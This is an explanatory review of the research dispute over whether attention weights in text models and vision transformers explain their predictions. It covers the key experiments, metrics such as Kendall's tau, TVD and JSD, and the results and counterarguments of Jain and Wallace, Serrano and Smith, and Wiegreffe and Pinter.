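# The "attention is not explanation" dispute and its transfer to vision transformers

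## Attention weights, heatmaps and the measures used to test them

An attention mechanism in a neural network computes a weighted sum of vectors. Each vector represents one piece of the input, such as a word or a small square of an image. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and set how much each vector contributes to the sum. The network computes new weights for every input, so a researcher can draw them over that input as a heatmap, called an attention map, with stronger shading where the weight is larger. Since 2019 researchers have disputed whether such a map shows why the network made its prediction, at first for models that process text and later for vision transformers, which process images.

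*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes a typical heatmap of a film review that concludes "what a waste of time". A network trained to tell negative reviews from positive ones gave the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the word "waste" stands out in the shading. Saying that "waste" was largely responsible for the low score is a fairly strong causal claim, because it implies that a different word in its place would have changed the score. The attention weights are intermediate numbers in the network's calculation, and whether they support this claim depends on where in the network they are and what they multiply.

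### One set of weights before the classifier

In the text models that Jain and Wallace tested, attention occurs once, just before the output. An encoder first turns the $T$ words of the text into $T$ vectors, $h_1$ to $h_T$. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once forwards and once backwards. A scoring function $\phi$ then compares each $h_t$ with a query vector $Q$, which in a question-answering task represents the question. A softmax converts the scores into weights:

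$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\phi(h_t, Q))}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(\phi(h_s, Q))}$$

With three words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network adds up the encoder's vectors in these proportions and passes the sum to a classifier:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the learned parameters, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability or a set of probabilities. The two common scoring functions are additive attention, which passes $h_t$ and $Q$ through a small neural network, and scaled dot-product attention, which divides their dot product by the square root of their dimension. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) note that the two functions generally give the same results.

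This layout gives the heatmap some initial credibility, because everything the classifier receives has passed through the weighted sum, and a vector with a weight of zero contributes nothing to it. But each weight applies to the vector $h_t$, which can contain information about other words. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), who introduced this form of attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built their encoder so that each vector would summarise the words before and after its position as well as the word at it. The vector at "waste" may therefore carry information from "what a" or from the other end of the review, although the heatmap shades only "waste". For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained models with a much simpler encoder, in which each $h_t$ depends only on its own word.

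### A matrix of weights in every head

Vision transformers (ViTs) use attention throughout the network. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, an architecture developed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ViT-Base, the smallest of their three main models, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The model flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers (three colour values for each of 256 pixels), multiplies the list by a learned matrix to obtain a token, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts a CLS token (short for "classification"), which does not represent any patch, at the front of the sequence.

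These 197 tokens go through 12 layers, each of which contains 12 self-attention heads working in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines the weight, and the weights then combine the values:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = Av$$

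$D_h$ is the length of the short vectors, 64 in ViT-Base. Row $i$ of the matrix $A$ holds the weights with which token $i$ draws on all 197 tokens, itself included, and every row sums to 1. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, multiplies them by a further learned matrix, and adds the result to the tokens that entered the layer. A small feed-forward network (MLP) then processes each token separately, again with an addition at the end:

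$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA denotes the 12 heads together, and LN is a rescaling step. The added terms $z_{\ell-1}$ and $z'_\ell$ are the skip connections. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector of the CLS token, not those of the other 196 tokens.

An average review in the film corpus that Jain and Wallace used has 179 words, so their network produces 179 weights for it, which can be shown directly on the text. For a single image, ViT-Base produces 144 matrices with 38,809 entries each, or about 5.6 million weights. That is too many to inspect, so making a single heatmap requires a rule for reducing them. One rule takes the CLS row from the heads of the last layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used another rule, attention rollout, on ViT-Large, a bigger model with 24 layers.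 They averaged the heads in each layer and multiplied the resulting matrices together across all layers. Based on these maps, they reported that the model attends to regions relevant to the class.

The choice of rule matters because the heads differ. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head's weights reach, averaged over 128 images. In the lowest layers, some heads already spread their weights over most of the image, while others concentrate them on nearby patches. In the second half of the network, most heads spread them widely, so a token in a late layer has had many chances to take in information from distant patches. Skip connections also make the weights harder to interpret, because they carry each token forward along a route that $A$ does not include. And because each weight multiplies a value vector, a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost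 nothing. The same is true of the vectors $h_t$ in the text models.

### How attention maps came to count as explanations

Researchers have treated attention weights as reasons for a model's output since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their translation system's weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and inferred from it which English positions were more important for each French word. French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area", and the large weights followed that reversal, which helps explain why people found this interpretation persuasive.

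A stronger claim comes from medicine, where doctors want reasons. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a network to assign diagnosis and treatment codes to clinical notes, using attention to select the most relevant segments of the note for each code. They had a physician evaluate these segments and concluded that the attention mechanism "identifies meaningful explanations". Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, had already called an attention model for health records "clinically interpretable".

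Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built the standard early example for images, a captioning system described in *Show, Attend and Tell*. A convolutional network divided a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of feature vectors, and a recurrent network wrote the caption one word at a time, with new weights over the grid for each word. To draw a map, they enlarged the grid of weights sixteenfold and blurred it. They wrote that the maps added an "extra layer of interpretability", on the evidence that the highlighted regions matched human intuition, and used them to diagnose errors, including a caption about a woman holding a clock. They also noted that the areas of the picture feeding neighbouring grid cells overlap heavily, which makes a bright spot less precise than it looks.

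Doubts about attention weights predate 2019. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the weights with word alignments that a conventional alignment program produced for the same sentences, and warned that the weights may pair words in ways that match neither the program's output nor intuition. The paper was about alignment, however, and hardly addressed why a model gives the output it does. Jain and Wallace listed six works that had presented attention as interpretable, and noted in a footnote that one of the two of them had done so himself.

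### Faithful and plausible explanations

A physician's approval and a match with intuition are evidence that people find an explanation convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other.

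Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between a convincing heatmap and a faithful one with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to trust the model when the heatmap looked sensible, yet every heatmap would be false as an account of how the model worked. They argue that human judgement therefore cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reasoned would need no explanation. Whether an explanation has to be faithful at all is also disputed. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others, which an experimenter can test by changing those parts.

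### Measuring what an input contributes

Gradient importance measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in one input. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the class score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, describe the standard version for images, which combines the derivatives for a pixel's three colours into a single number. A word has no numerical value to change, so Jain and Wallace used the vector that encodes it, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the entry for that word and zeros elsewhere. Holding the attention weights fixed, they took the absolute value of the derivative at the 1. Samek and colleagues point out that a derivative indicates what change would make a picture more or less like a car, not what makes it a car.

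Leave-one-out importance is cruder and easier to interpret. It measures how much the prediction changes when one input is deleted and the model is run again. If the film review scores 0.30 without "waste" instead of 0.01, the word's importance is 0.29. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had developed the general idea in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), with a method that erases parts of a model's internal representation as well as whole words. Leave-one-out importance is less reliable when inputs are redundant. If a review contains both "waste" and "dreadful", and either is enough for a negative score, deleting one at a time makes both look unimportant.

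The effect of deleting a word also depends on where the deletion happens. Removing the word from the text removes its influence on every $h_t$. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith instead deleted at the attention layer. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, so the three weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The rescaling keeps the weighted sum from shrinking to a size the classifier never received in training. This method isolates the attention layer, but it leaves in place any information the encoder has already copied from the deleted position into its neighbours.

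A perturbation test extends deletion from single inputs to a whole ranking. The experimenter removes or scrambles inputs one after another, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the prediction after each step. A steep early fall counts in the heatmap's favour. If the experimenter reverses the order, the prediction should hold steady for a long time. Samek and colleagues developed the test for images and used it to compare three kinds of heatmap on three large collections of photographs. Gradient heatmaps did worse than those from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Both kinds looked like explanations, so only the test could rank them without relying on personal taste.

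### Comparing two rankings, two predictions, two maps

Three statistics recur in the dispute. Kendall's tau ($\tau$) compares two rankings of the same items by going through every pair of items and checking whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If attention ranks four words A, B, C, D and the gradient ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs agree and $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no correspondence and −1 means complete reversal. Every pair counts equally, which is a drawback for long texts. A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs, most of them between words that hardly matter, and Jain and Wallace concede that such words may add noise and lower $\tau$.

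Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two predictions are:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

If a model's prediction changes from 90% negative and 10% positive to 70% negative and 30% positive, the total variation distance between the two predictions is $(0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the distance between two attention maps, Jain and Wallace used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each map with the average of the two, $m = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$:

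$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, m), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

Over two words, the maps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a JSD of about 0.37. Two maps with no overlap have the maximum JSD, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, whatever the length of the text. JSD does not depend on the words' positions or meanings. If all the weight moves from "waste" to the next word, the JSD is 0.69, the same as if it had moved to the far end of the review, even though a bidirectional encoder may have given the two neighbouring vectors much the same content.

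## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

Jain and Wallace tested two expectations that should hold if attention weights faithfully explain predictions. The weights should rank the words of a text in roughly the same order as other measures of importance do. Moving the weights to different words should also change the prediction, because a heatmap of the weights explains little if the network would have given the same output with different weights. They trained models on a range of text tasks and found that neither expectation held reliably. Their title is blunter than their conclusion, where they call the ability of attention to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially when the encoder mixes information between words.

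For a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", Kendall's $\tau$ between the attention weights and gradient importance is only 0.29. Shuffling the weights among the words changed the model's score of 0.01 by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also constructed a set of weights that emphasises "was" instead of "waste" and still gives a score of 0.01. Someone who saw only a heatmap of these weights would conclude that "was" made the review negative. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible.

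### Agreement with gradients and deletion

The correlation test covered seven two-class tasks, four question-answering tasks and one natural language inference task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the mean $\tau$ between attention and each importance measure. Where it gives a range, the range covers the classes of a dataset or, for bAbI (a set of artificial reasoning puzzles), three separate tasks.

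| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, single-word encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets on drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
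| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI puzzles | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

For the BiLSTM classifiers, the mean correlation $\tau$ between attention weights and gradients ranges from 0.08 to 0.47. Without ties, two rankings put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of word pairs in the same order, so 0.08 means agreement on 54% of pairs, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, and 0.47 means about 74%. The classifiers whose encoder treats each word separately reach 0.65 to 0.81, or about 83% to 91% of pairs.

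The abstract describes attention weights as "frequently uncorrelated" with gradients, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. In nearly every full-length film review, the correlation was statistically significant, although it averaged only 0.37. Long texts have so many word pairs that even a weak correlation passes a significance test. On most of the datasets, the two rankings are only loosely related. Jain and Wallace admit that it is subjective how strong the correlation should be before anyone relies on it.

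Their way of computing the gradient matters for the comparison. They treated the attention weights as constants, so that the gradient would measure how the output responds to a slightly different word that keeps the weight shown in the heatmap. This leaves out one route of influence, since a word can also act by drawing weight away from other words. In a two-class model, the gradient importance of word $t$ is then

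$$g_t \propto \left|\sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_j \, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

where $x_t$ is the numerical encoding of the word. In a BiLSTM every $h_j$ may depend on word $t$. A word with a tiny weight of its own can therefore have a large gradient, because it has altered vectors elsewhere in the text that do have large weights. If the encoder treats each word separately, only the term with $j = t$ remains:

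$$g_t \propto \alpha_t \left|\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

With the simple encoder, the attention weight is a factor of the gradient importance, so some of the high agreement follows from the arithmetic. Some agreement with deletion is also expected, because a word with almost no weight has almost no other way to affect the model. Jain and Wallace expected the simple encoder to do better for this reason. They suspected that the trouble with the BiLSTM comes from computing attention over vectors that all the words may have influenced, then displaying the weights over the original words.

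### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether different weights would give a different prediction by changing only the weights and keeping the encoder's vectors fixed. In the permutation test, they randomly reassigned a text's weights to its words, ran the classifier on the new weighted sum, and measured the total variation distance between the new prediction and the original. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median. If one word has most of the weight, shuffling almost always moves that weight to another word, so the prediction should change. But they found many texts in which a single word had a large weight and the median change was close to zero.

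Random shuffles may miss the most damaging alternatives, so they also searched for them. An adversarial attention distribution is a set of weights as different as possible from the model's own that leaves the prediction nearly unchanged. With $\alpha$ for the model's weights and $\tilde\alpha^{(1)}$ to $\tilde\alpha^{(k)}$ for the alternatives, the search maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha^{(i)}, \tilde\alpha^{(j)})$$

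$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha^{(i)}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original map, and the second pushes them away from one another. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, because small changes spread over many possible answers add up to a larger distance. In practice, Jain and Wallace replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it and ran a standard gradient-based optimiser. For each text, they recorded the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

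That JSD came close to its maximum of 0.69 for many texts. It tended to be lower when the original map gave one word a very high weight, but the search still found a very different map for many such texts in every dataset.

Some of these alternative heatmaps are less troubling than others. In one bAbI puzzle, the model must work out where Sandra is from the sentences "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden". *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the original heatmap as focused on the garden that Sandra travelled to, and the adversarial one on the garden that John travelled to. The output changed by 0.003. The two maps suggest different accounts of how the model reached its answer, but both highlight the word "garden", which is the correct answer, so a large change in the prediction would have been surprising.

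The main exception was the diabetes task, specifically the hospital notes that the model classified as positive. Shuffling the weights for these notes changed the prediction substantially. The search also could not find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction, though it found them easily for negative notes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of the diagnosis, and that the prediction drops when these words lose their weight.

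### Why different weights give the same prediction

Adversarial weights exist because of how the classifier uses the weighted sum. In a two-class model, the score before the final conversion to a probability is

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The number $s_t$ is what token $t$ would contribute to the score if it had all the attention weight. The output depends on the weights only through the weighted sum of the $s_t$, so any two sets of weights that produce the same weighted sum give exactly the same prediction.

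Take four tokens with $s = (3, 3, -1, 0)$. The weights $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ give $2.1 + 0.3 - 0.1 + 0 = 2.3$, and the weights $(0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1)$ also give 2.3, so the probability is about 0.91 in both cases. The JSD between the two maps is about 0.25, and one heatmap is darkest on the first token and the other on the second. Neither map shows that the two tokens are equally strong evidence for the same class, because that information is in $s$, not the weights.

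Long texts allow many such exchanges. A review of 179 words has 178 weights that can vary independently, and holding the score fixed removes only one degree of freedom. The tolerance allows even more exchanges when the model is confident. The film review's prediction was 0.01, so any weights that produce an output below 0.02 qualify, which means any score below about −3.9 is acceptable.

The same sum explains why the search did not find very different weights for the positive diabetes notes. Suppose that $s = (6, 0, 0, 0)$ and the weights are again $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, for a score of 4.2. The first token must keep its weight of 0.7 to preserve that score, so only the remaining 0.3 can move, and the JSD cannot exceed about 0.10. A note with one decisive word is close to this case. In a note with no sign of diabetes, no particular word makes it negative, so many tokens have similar values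 of $s_t$ and the weights can change almost freely without changing the score. When a prediction rests on the absence of evidence, it is hard to see how only one heatmap over the words could fit it.

Averaged over all possible shuffles of the attention weights, the score is the plain mean of the $s_t$, because each weight is equally likely to go to each token. For $s = (3, 3, -1, 0)$ that mean is 1.25, compared with 2.3 under the original weights. If shuffling hardly changes a prediction, the model's weighted average was probably close to a plain average.

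Recurrent encoders make this more likely. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how closely the vectors from an LSTM encoder point in the same direction. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each vector and the mean vector, so it is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets and was much lower for vectors with random directions. When the encoder vectors $h_t$ are similar, all weighted averages of them are similar too. Mohankumar and colleagues give this as one potential reason why attention weights in such models are not always faithful.

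An adversarial distribution shows that the prediction did not require that particular heatmap. It is less clear that it also shows the heatmap is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer itself might assign the adversarial weights a low probability. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter raised a related objection later in 2019, that weights altered after training do not come from a model anyone could have trained. Other researchers have since trained whole models to hide which inputs they use. Jain and Wallace also accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They say the model should then highlight all of them, but recognise that others may be satisfied with a map that shows only enough evidence for the prediction.

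### Erasing weights at the attention layer

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested a weaker requirement, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect on the output. The weights did not also have to account for the original words. Failing this test would be more serious, because the failure could not be attributed to the encoder mixing information across words. They counted a decision flip whenever zeroing the weights of one or more vectors changed the most probable class.

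Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some were hierarchical attention networks, in which one attention layer combines words into sentence vectors and a later one combines those into a document vector. Others had a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith always tested the last attention layer. For the encoder, they used either a recurrent network that processes the full text, a convolutional network that covers only two words (or sentences) on either side, or no encoder.

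Serrano and Smith compared the effect of erasing the vector with the highest attention weight with that of erasing another chosen at random. The result was moderately encouraging. Erasing the highest-weighted vector nearly always changed the output distribution more, and in the exceptions the two weights were usually almost equal. But even where the weights differed by as much as 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the hierarchical recurrent models, erasing the top vector flipped the decision and erasing the random one did not in about 8% to 12% of texts. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure flipped it. Part of the reason is redundancy, as when several sentences of a question each show that it is about sport. Serrano and Smith were still surprised, because these models usually attend over ten sentences or fewer.

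The four-token example behaves the same way. Erasing the first token, which has a weight of 0.7, leaves the other three with weights of one third each and a score of 0.67, so the prediction stays positive. It turns negative, with a score of −0.5, only after the second token is also erased. Someone who stopped after one erasure would conclude that no token mattered much.

Serrano and Smith therefore erased vectors cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few erasures. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of gradient and weight. The attention order often needed fewer erasures than the random order, but it often needed more than the gradient order. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient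 order flipped the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In ten of those models, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order in more than half of all texts. The product often did slightly better than the gradient.

This ordering of the methods is unsurprising given the formula for the score. In the two-class model above, the gradient of the score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $s_t$, and multiplying it by the weight gives $\alpha_t s_t$, which is exactly what the token adds to the score. The attention weight alone leaves out $s_t$, including its sign. A vector with a large weight and a negative $s_t$ counts against the predicted class, so erasing it makes the decision firmer. To that extent the test favours the gradient, which is computed for one class, unlike the weight. Serrano and Smith mention a looser standard, under which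 high weights would only need to mark vectors that push towards any class, but they had no good way to test it.

None of the rankings produced short explanations for the recurrent models. For some combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the texts kept their predicted class until nearly every vector had been erased. In models that attend over hundreds of words, the highest-weighted words were often not the reason for the decision, and the predicted class changed only after many vectors with small weights had been erased.

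Most of these results depended on the encoder. Decisions flipped much earlier with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and earlier still with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, although the product of the two still often beat it. This fits the contrast Jain and Wallace found between their two encoders. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many vectors. Removing a recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points in the models with one attention layer, so a developer who wants more readable weights gives up some accuracy.

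Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator", a milder verdict than the title "Attention is not Explanation". They limit this conclusion to text classification and the last attention layer. They did not test self-attention or multiple heads, which transformers use, and they warn that these may behave differently.

### When importance measures disagree with one another

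When attention disagrees with gradients, the gradients could be at fault, and Jain and Wallace do not claim that either gradients or leave-one-out give the true importance of a word. They reply that these two measures agree with each other much better than either agrees with attention. On average, the $\tau$ between gradients and leave-one-out is more than 0.2 higher than the $\tau$ between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the $\tau$ between attention and gradients. SNLI is the only exception they report. Unimportant words add noise to $\tau$, but this noise should lower all of these correlations alike. It should also affect the simple encoder, where the agreement between attention and leave-one-out was still about 0.375 higher on average than with the BiLSTM.

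Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, repeated the correlation test on the two film review datasets and obtained slightly lower values than the original ones. They then tested the effect of leaving out unimportant words. They replaced the softmax with sparsemax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero, and compared only the top words in each ranking, taking as many as had non-zero weights. With additive attention, the mean correlations rose from 0.21–0.34 over all words to 0.72–0.91 over the top words. With scaled dot-product attention, the correlations over the top words were only 0.01–0.26 on the short sentences of SST. The correlations also varied widely between texts, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 for additive attention. The result matters because people tend to read a heatmap for its few darkest words, but it is too uneven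 to support attention as an explanation in general.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, then tested whether the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out extends to newer importance measures. They used five:

- LIME masks words at random many times and fits a simple model to the network's outputs.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
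- DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a blank input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, a method for dividing the prediction among the inputs, and use Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively to do so.

They applied all five to a BiLSTM like the one in the original study and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout to reduce the attention matrices to a single ranking. The averages below cover five datasets and exclude pairs in which one method is a SHAP version built on the other.

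| Mean $\tau$ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Importance measures with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with importance measures | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Jain and Wallace's reply holds for the BiLSTM, where the newer measures agree with one another more than twice as well as they agree with attention. The gap is wider on single film reviews. On IMDB, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlate at 0.73, while attention correlates with the newer measures at 0.25 at most. The reply fails for DistilBERT, where attention agrees with the other five measures slightly better than they agree among themselves. If low agreement disqualified attention in this model, it would disqualify those five too. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, correlate at only 0.04 to 0.18.

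*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a fuller version of the study, urges researchers to stop judging attention by rank correlation. It gives two reasons besides its numerical results. First, heatmaps that look alike can have a $\tau$ near zero. In one sentence from a film review, nearly all the methods marked "technically" as important, although the average correlation between the methods was 0.01. Second, the test assumes that there is one correct ranking for every method to find. When two words together make one sentence contradict another, nobody can say which word should rank first.

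Explanation methods also disagree on other kinds of data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared methods on COMPAS, a tabular dataset about criminal defendants, and found negative rank correlations on several cases for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports the reverse of the usual result for attention on the summarisation dataset XSum. Attention and DeepLIFT had the highest rank correlation of any pair, at 0.64, and LIME was the outlier. A researcher who judged explanations by their agreement would have to call attention a good explanation there and a bad one in a BiLSTM, without learning what either model used to make its predictions.

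Neely and colleagues' alternative is less convincing. They suggest trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations fit human intuition, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. As Jacovi and Goldberg had argued, such judgements measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The 2021 version recommended only diagnostic tests.

The objection to rank correlation does not apply to Serrano and Smith's erasure experiments, which measured the effect on the prediction directly and did not depend on another method being right. Their results are the stronger part of the case, though only for the kinds of model they tested. Those models and the ones in the original study may also have relied little on attention. When Neely and colleagues gave every word in their BiLSTM the same weight, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of the five datasets and rose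 slightly on IMDB. The same change lowered DistilBERT's accuracy from 78% to 60% on one of the inference datasets.

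## The case that attention can be an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace (2019). They argued only that the earlier experiments had failed to rule out attention as an explanation, not that attention weights explain predictions in general. They found the correlation experiments convincing but challenged the counterfactual ones, in which Jain and Wallace shuffled a trained model's attention weights, or replaced them with adversarial ones, and found that the prediction barely changed.

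### Why the weights cannot be swapped freely

A scoring function computes the attention weights. Training adjusts its parameters together with those of the encoder and the classifier, so each part depends on the others. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from these parameters and searched for new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention was a candidate explanation because training had led the model to weight those words and not others, and that detaching the weights removes this link.

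Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. The IMDB test set has 4,356 reviews averaging about 179 words, so the search could set some 780,000 weights individually. A real attention layer has to produce all of them from a single set of parameters, so a change that moves weight from "waste" to "was" in one review will shift weights in other reviews too. Jain and Wallace showed that suitable weights exist, but not that any trained model would produce them.

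Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject exclusivity, the requirement that no very different explanation should fit the same prediction equally well. They argue that people offer attention as one explanation of a prediction, without claiming that it is the only one. In a two-class model, a search unsurprisingly finds other weightings that give the same score, but the model still used one particular weighting. They add that shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more on the CNN questions, where the output is more open-ended.

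This argument is weaker than the one about trained parameters, and Wiegreffe and Pinter partly concede this. They accept exclusivity as a reasonable requirement if an explanation is meant to show how the whole model gets from inputs to outputs. If a model can produce several very different sets of attention weights for the same prediction, we can't understand the model by looking at them. It is still unsettled whether trained models can do this, and how easily.

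In a talk with the same title as the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter named three conditions that attention should meet if it is a faithful explanation. The model should need attention to perform well, the attention weights should be hard to manipulate, and they should remain useful in a model that cannot see the context of each word. They tested these conditions on six of the two-class tasks, using a BiLSTM with additive attention, as Jain and Wallace had. They left out the tweets on drug reactions because some were no longer available.

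### Models that do not need attention

If a model does just as well without learned attention, its attention weights can explain little about its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a variant of each model that gives every word the same weight, so the classifier receives the plain average of the encoder's vectors. The scores are F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the positive class.

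| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

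"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that attention is not explanation "if you don't need it", and it drops the two news tasks from its remaining experiments because their models didn't need attention. This removes some of the most striking evidence against attention, since one of those tasks, classifying hockey and baseball posts, had the lowest correlation between attention and gradients of any task in "Attention is not Explanation".

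The cut-off is rather loose, though. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST, with a difference of 0.009, as a borderline case but dropped 20 Newsgroups, with a difference of 0.008. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 posts, so a difference of 0.008 amounts to two or three posts.

Another difficulty is that the uniform variant is a separate model, trained from the start with uniform attention weights. Its good score shows that the task does not require learned attention weights, but the original model may still depend on the ones it learned. To find out, a researcher would have to make the trained model's weights uniform, which is close to the kind of interference that Wiegreffe and Pinter object to.

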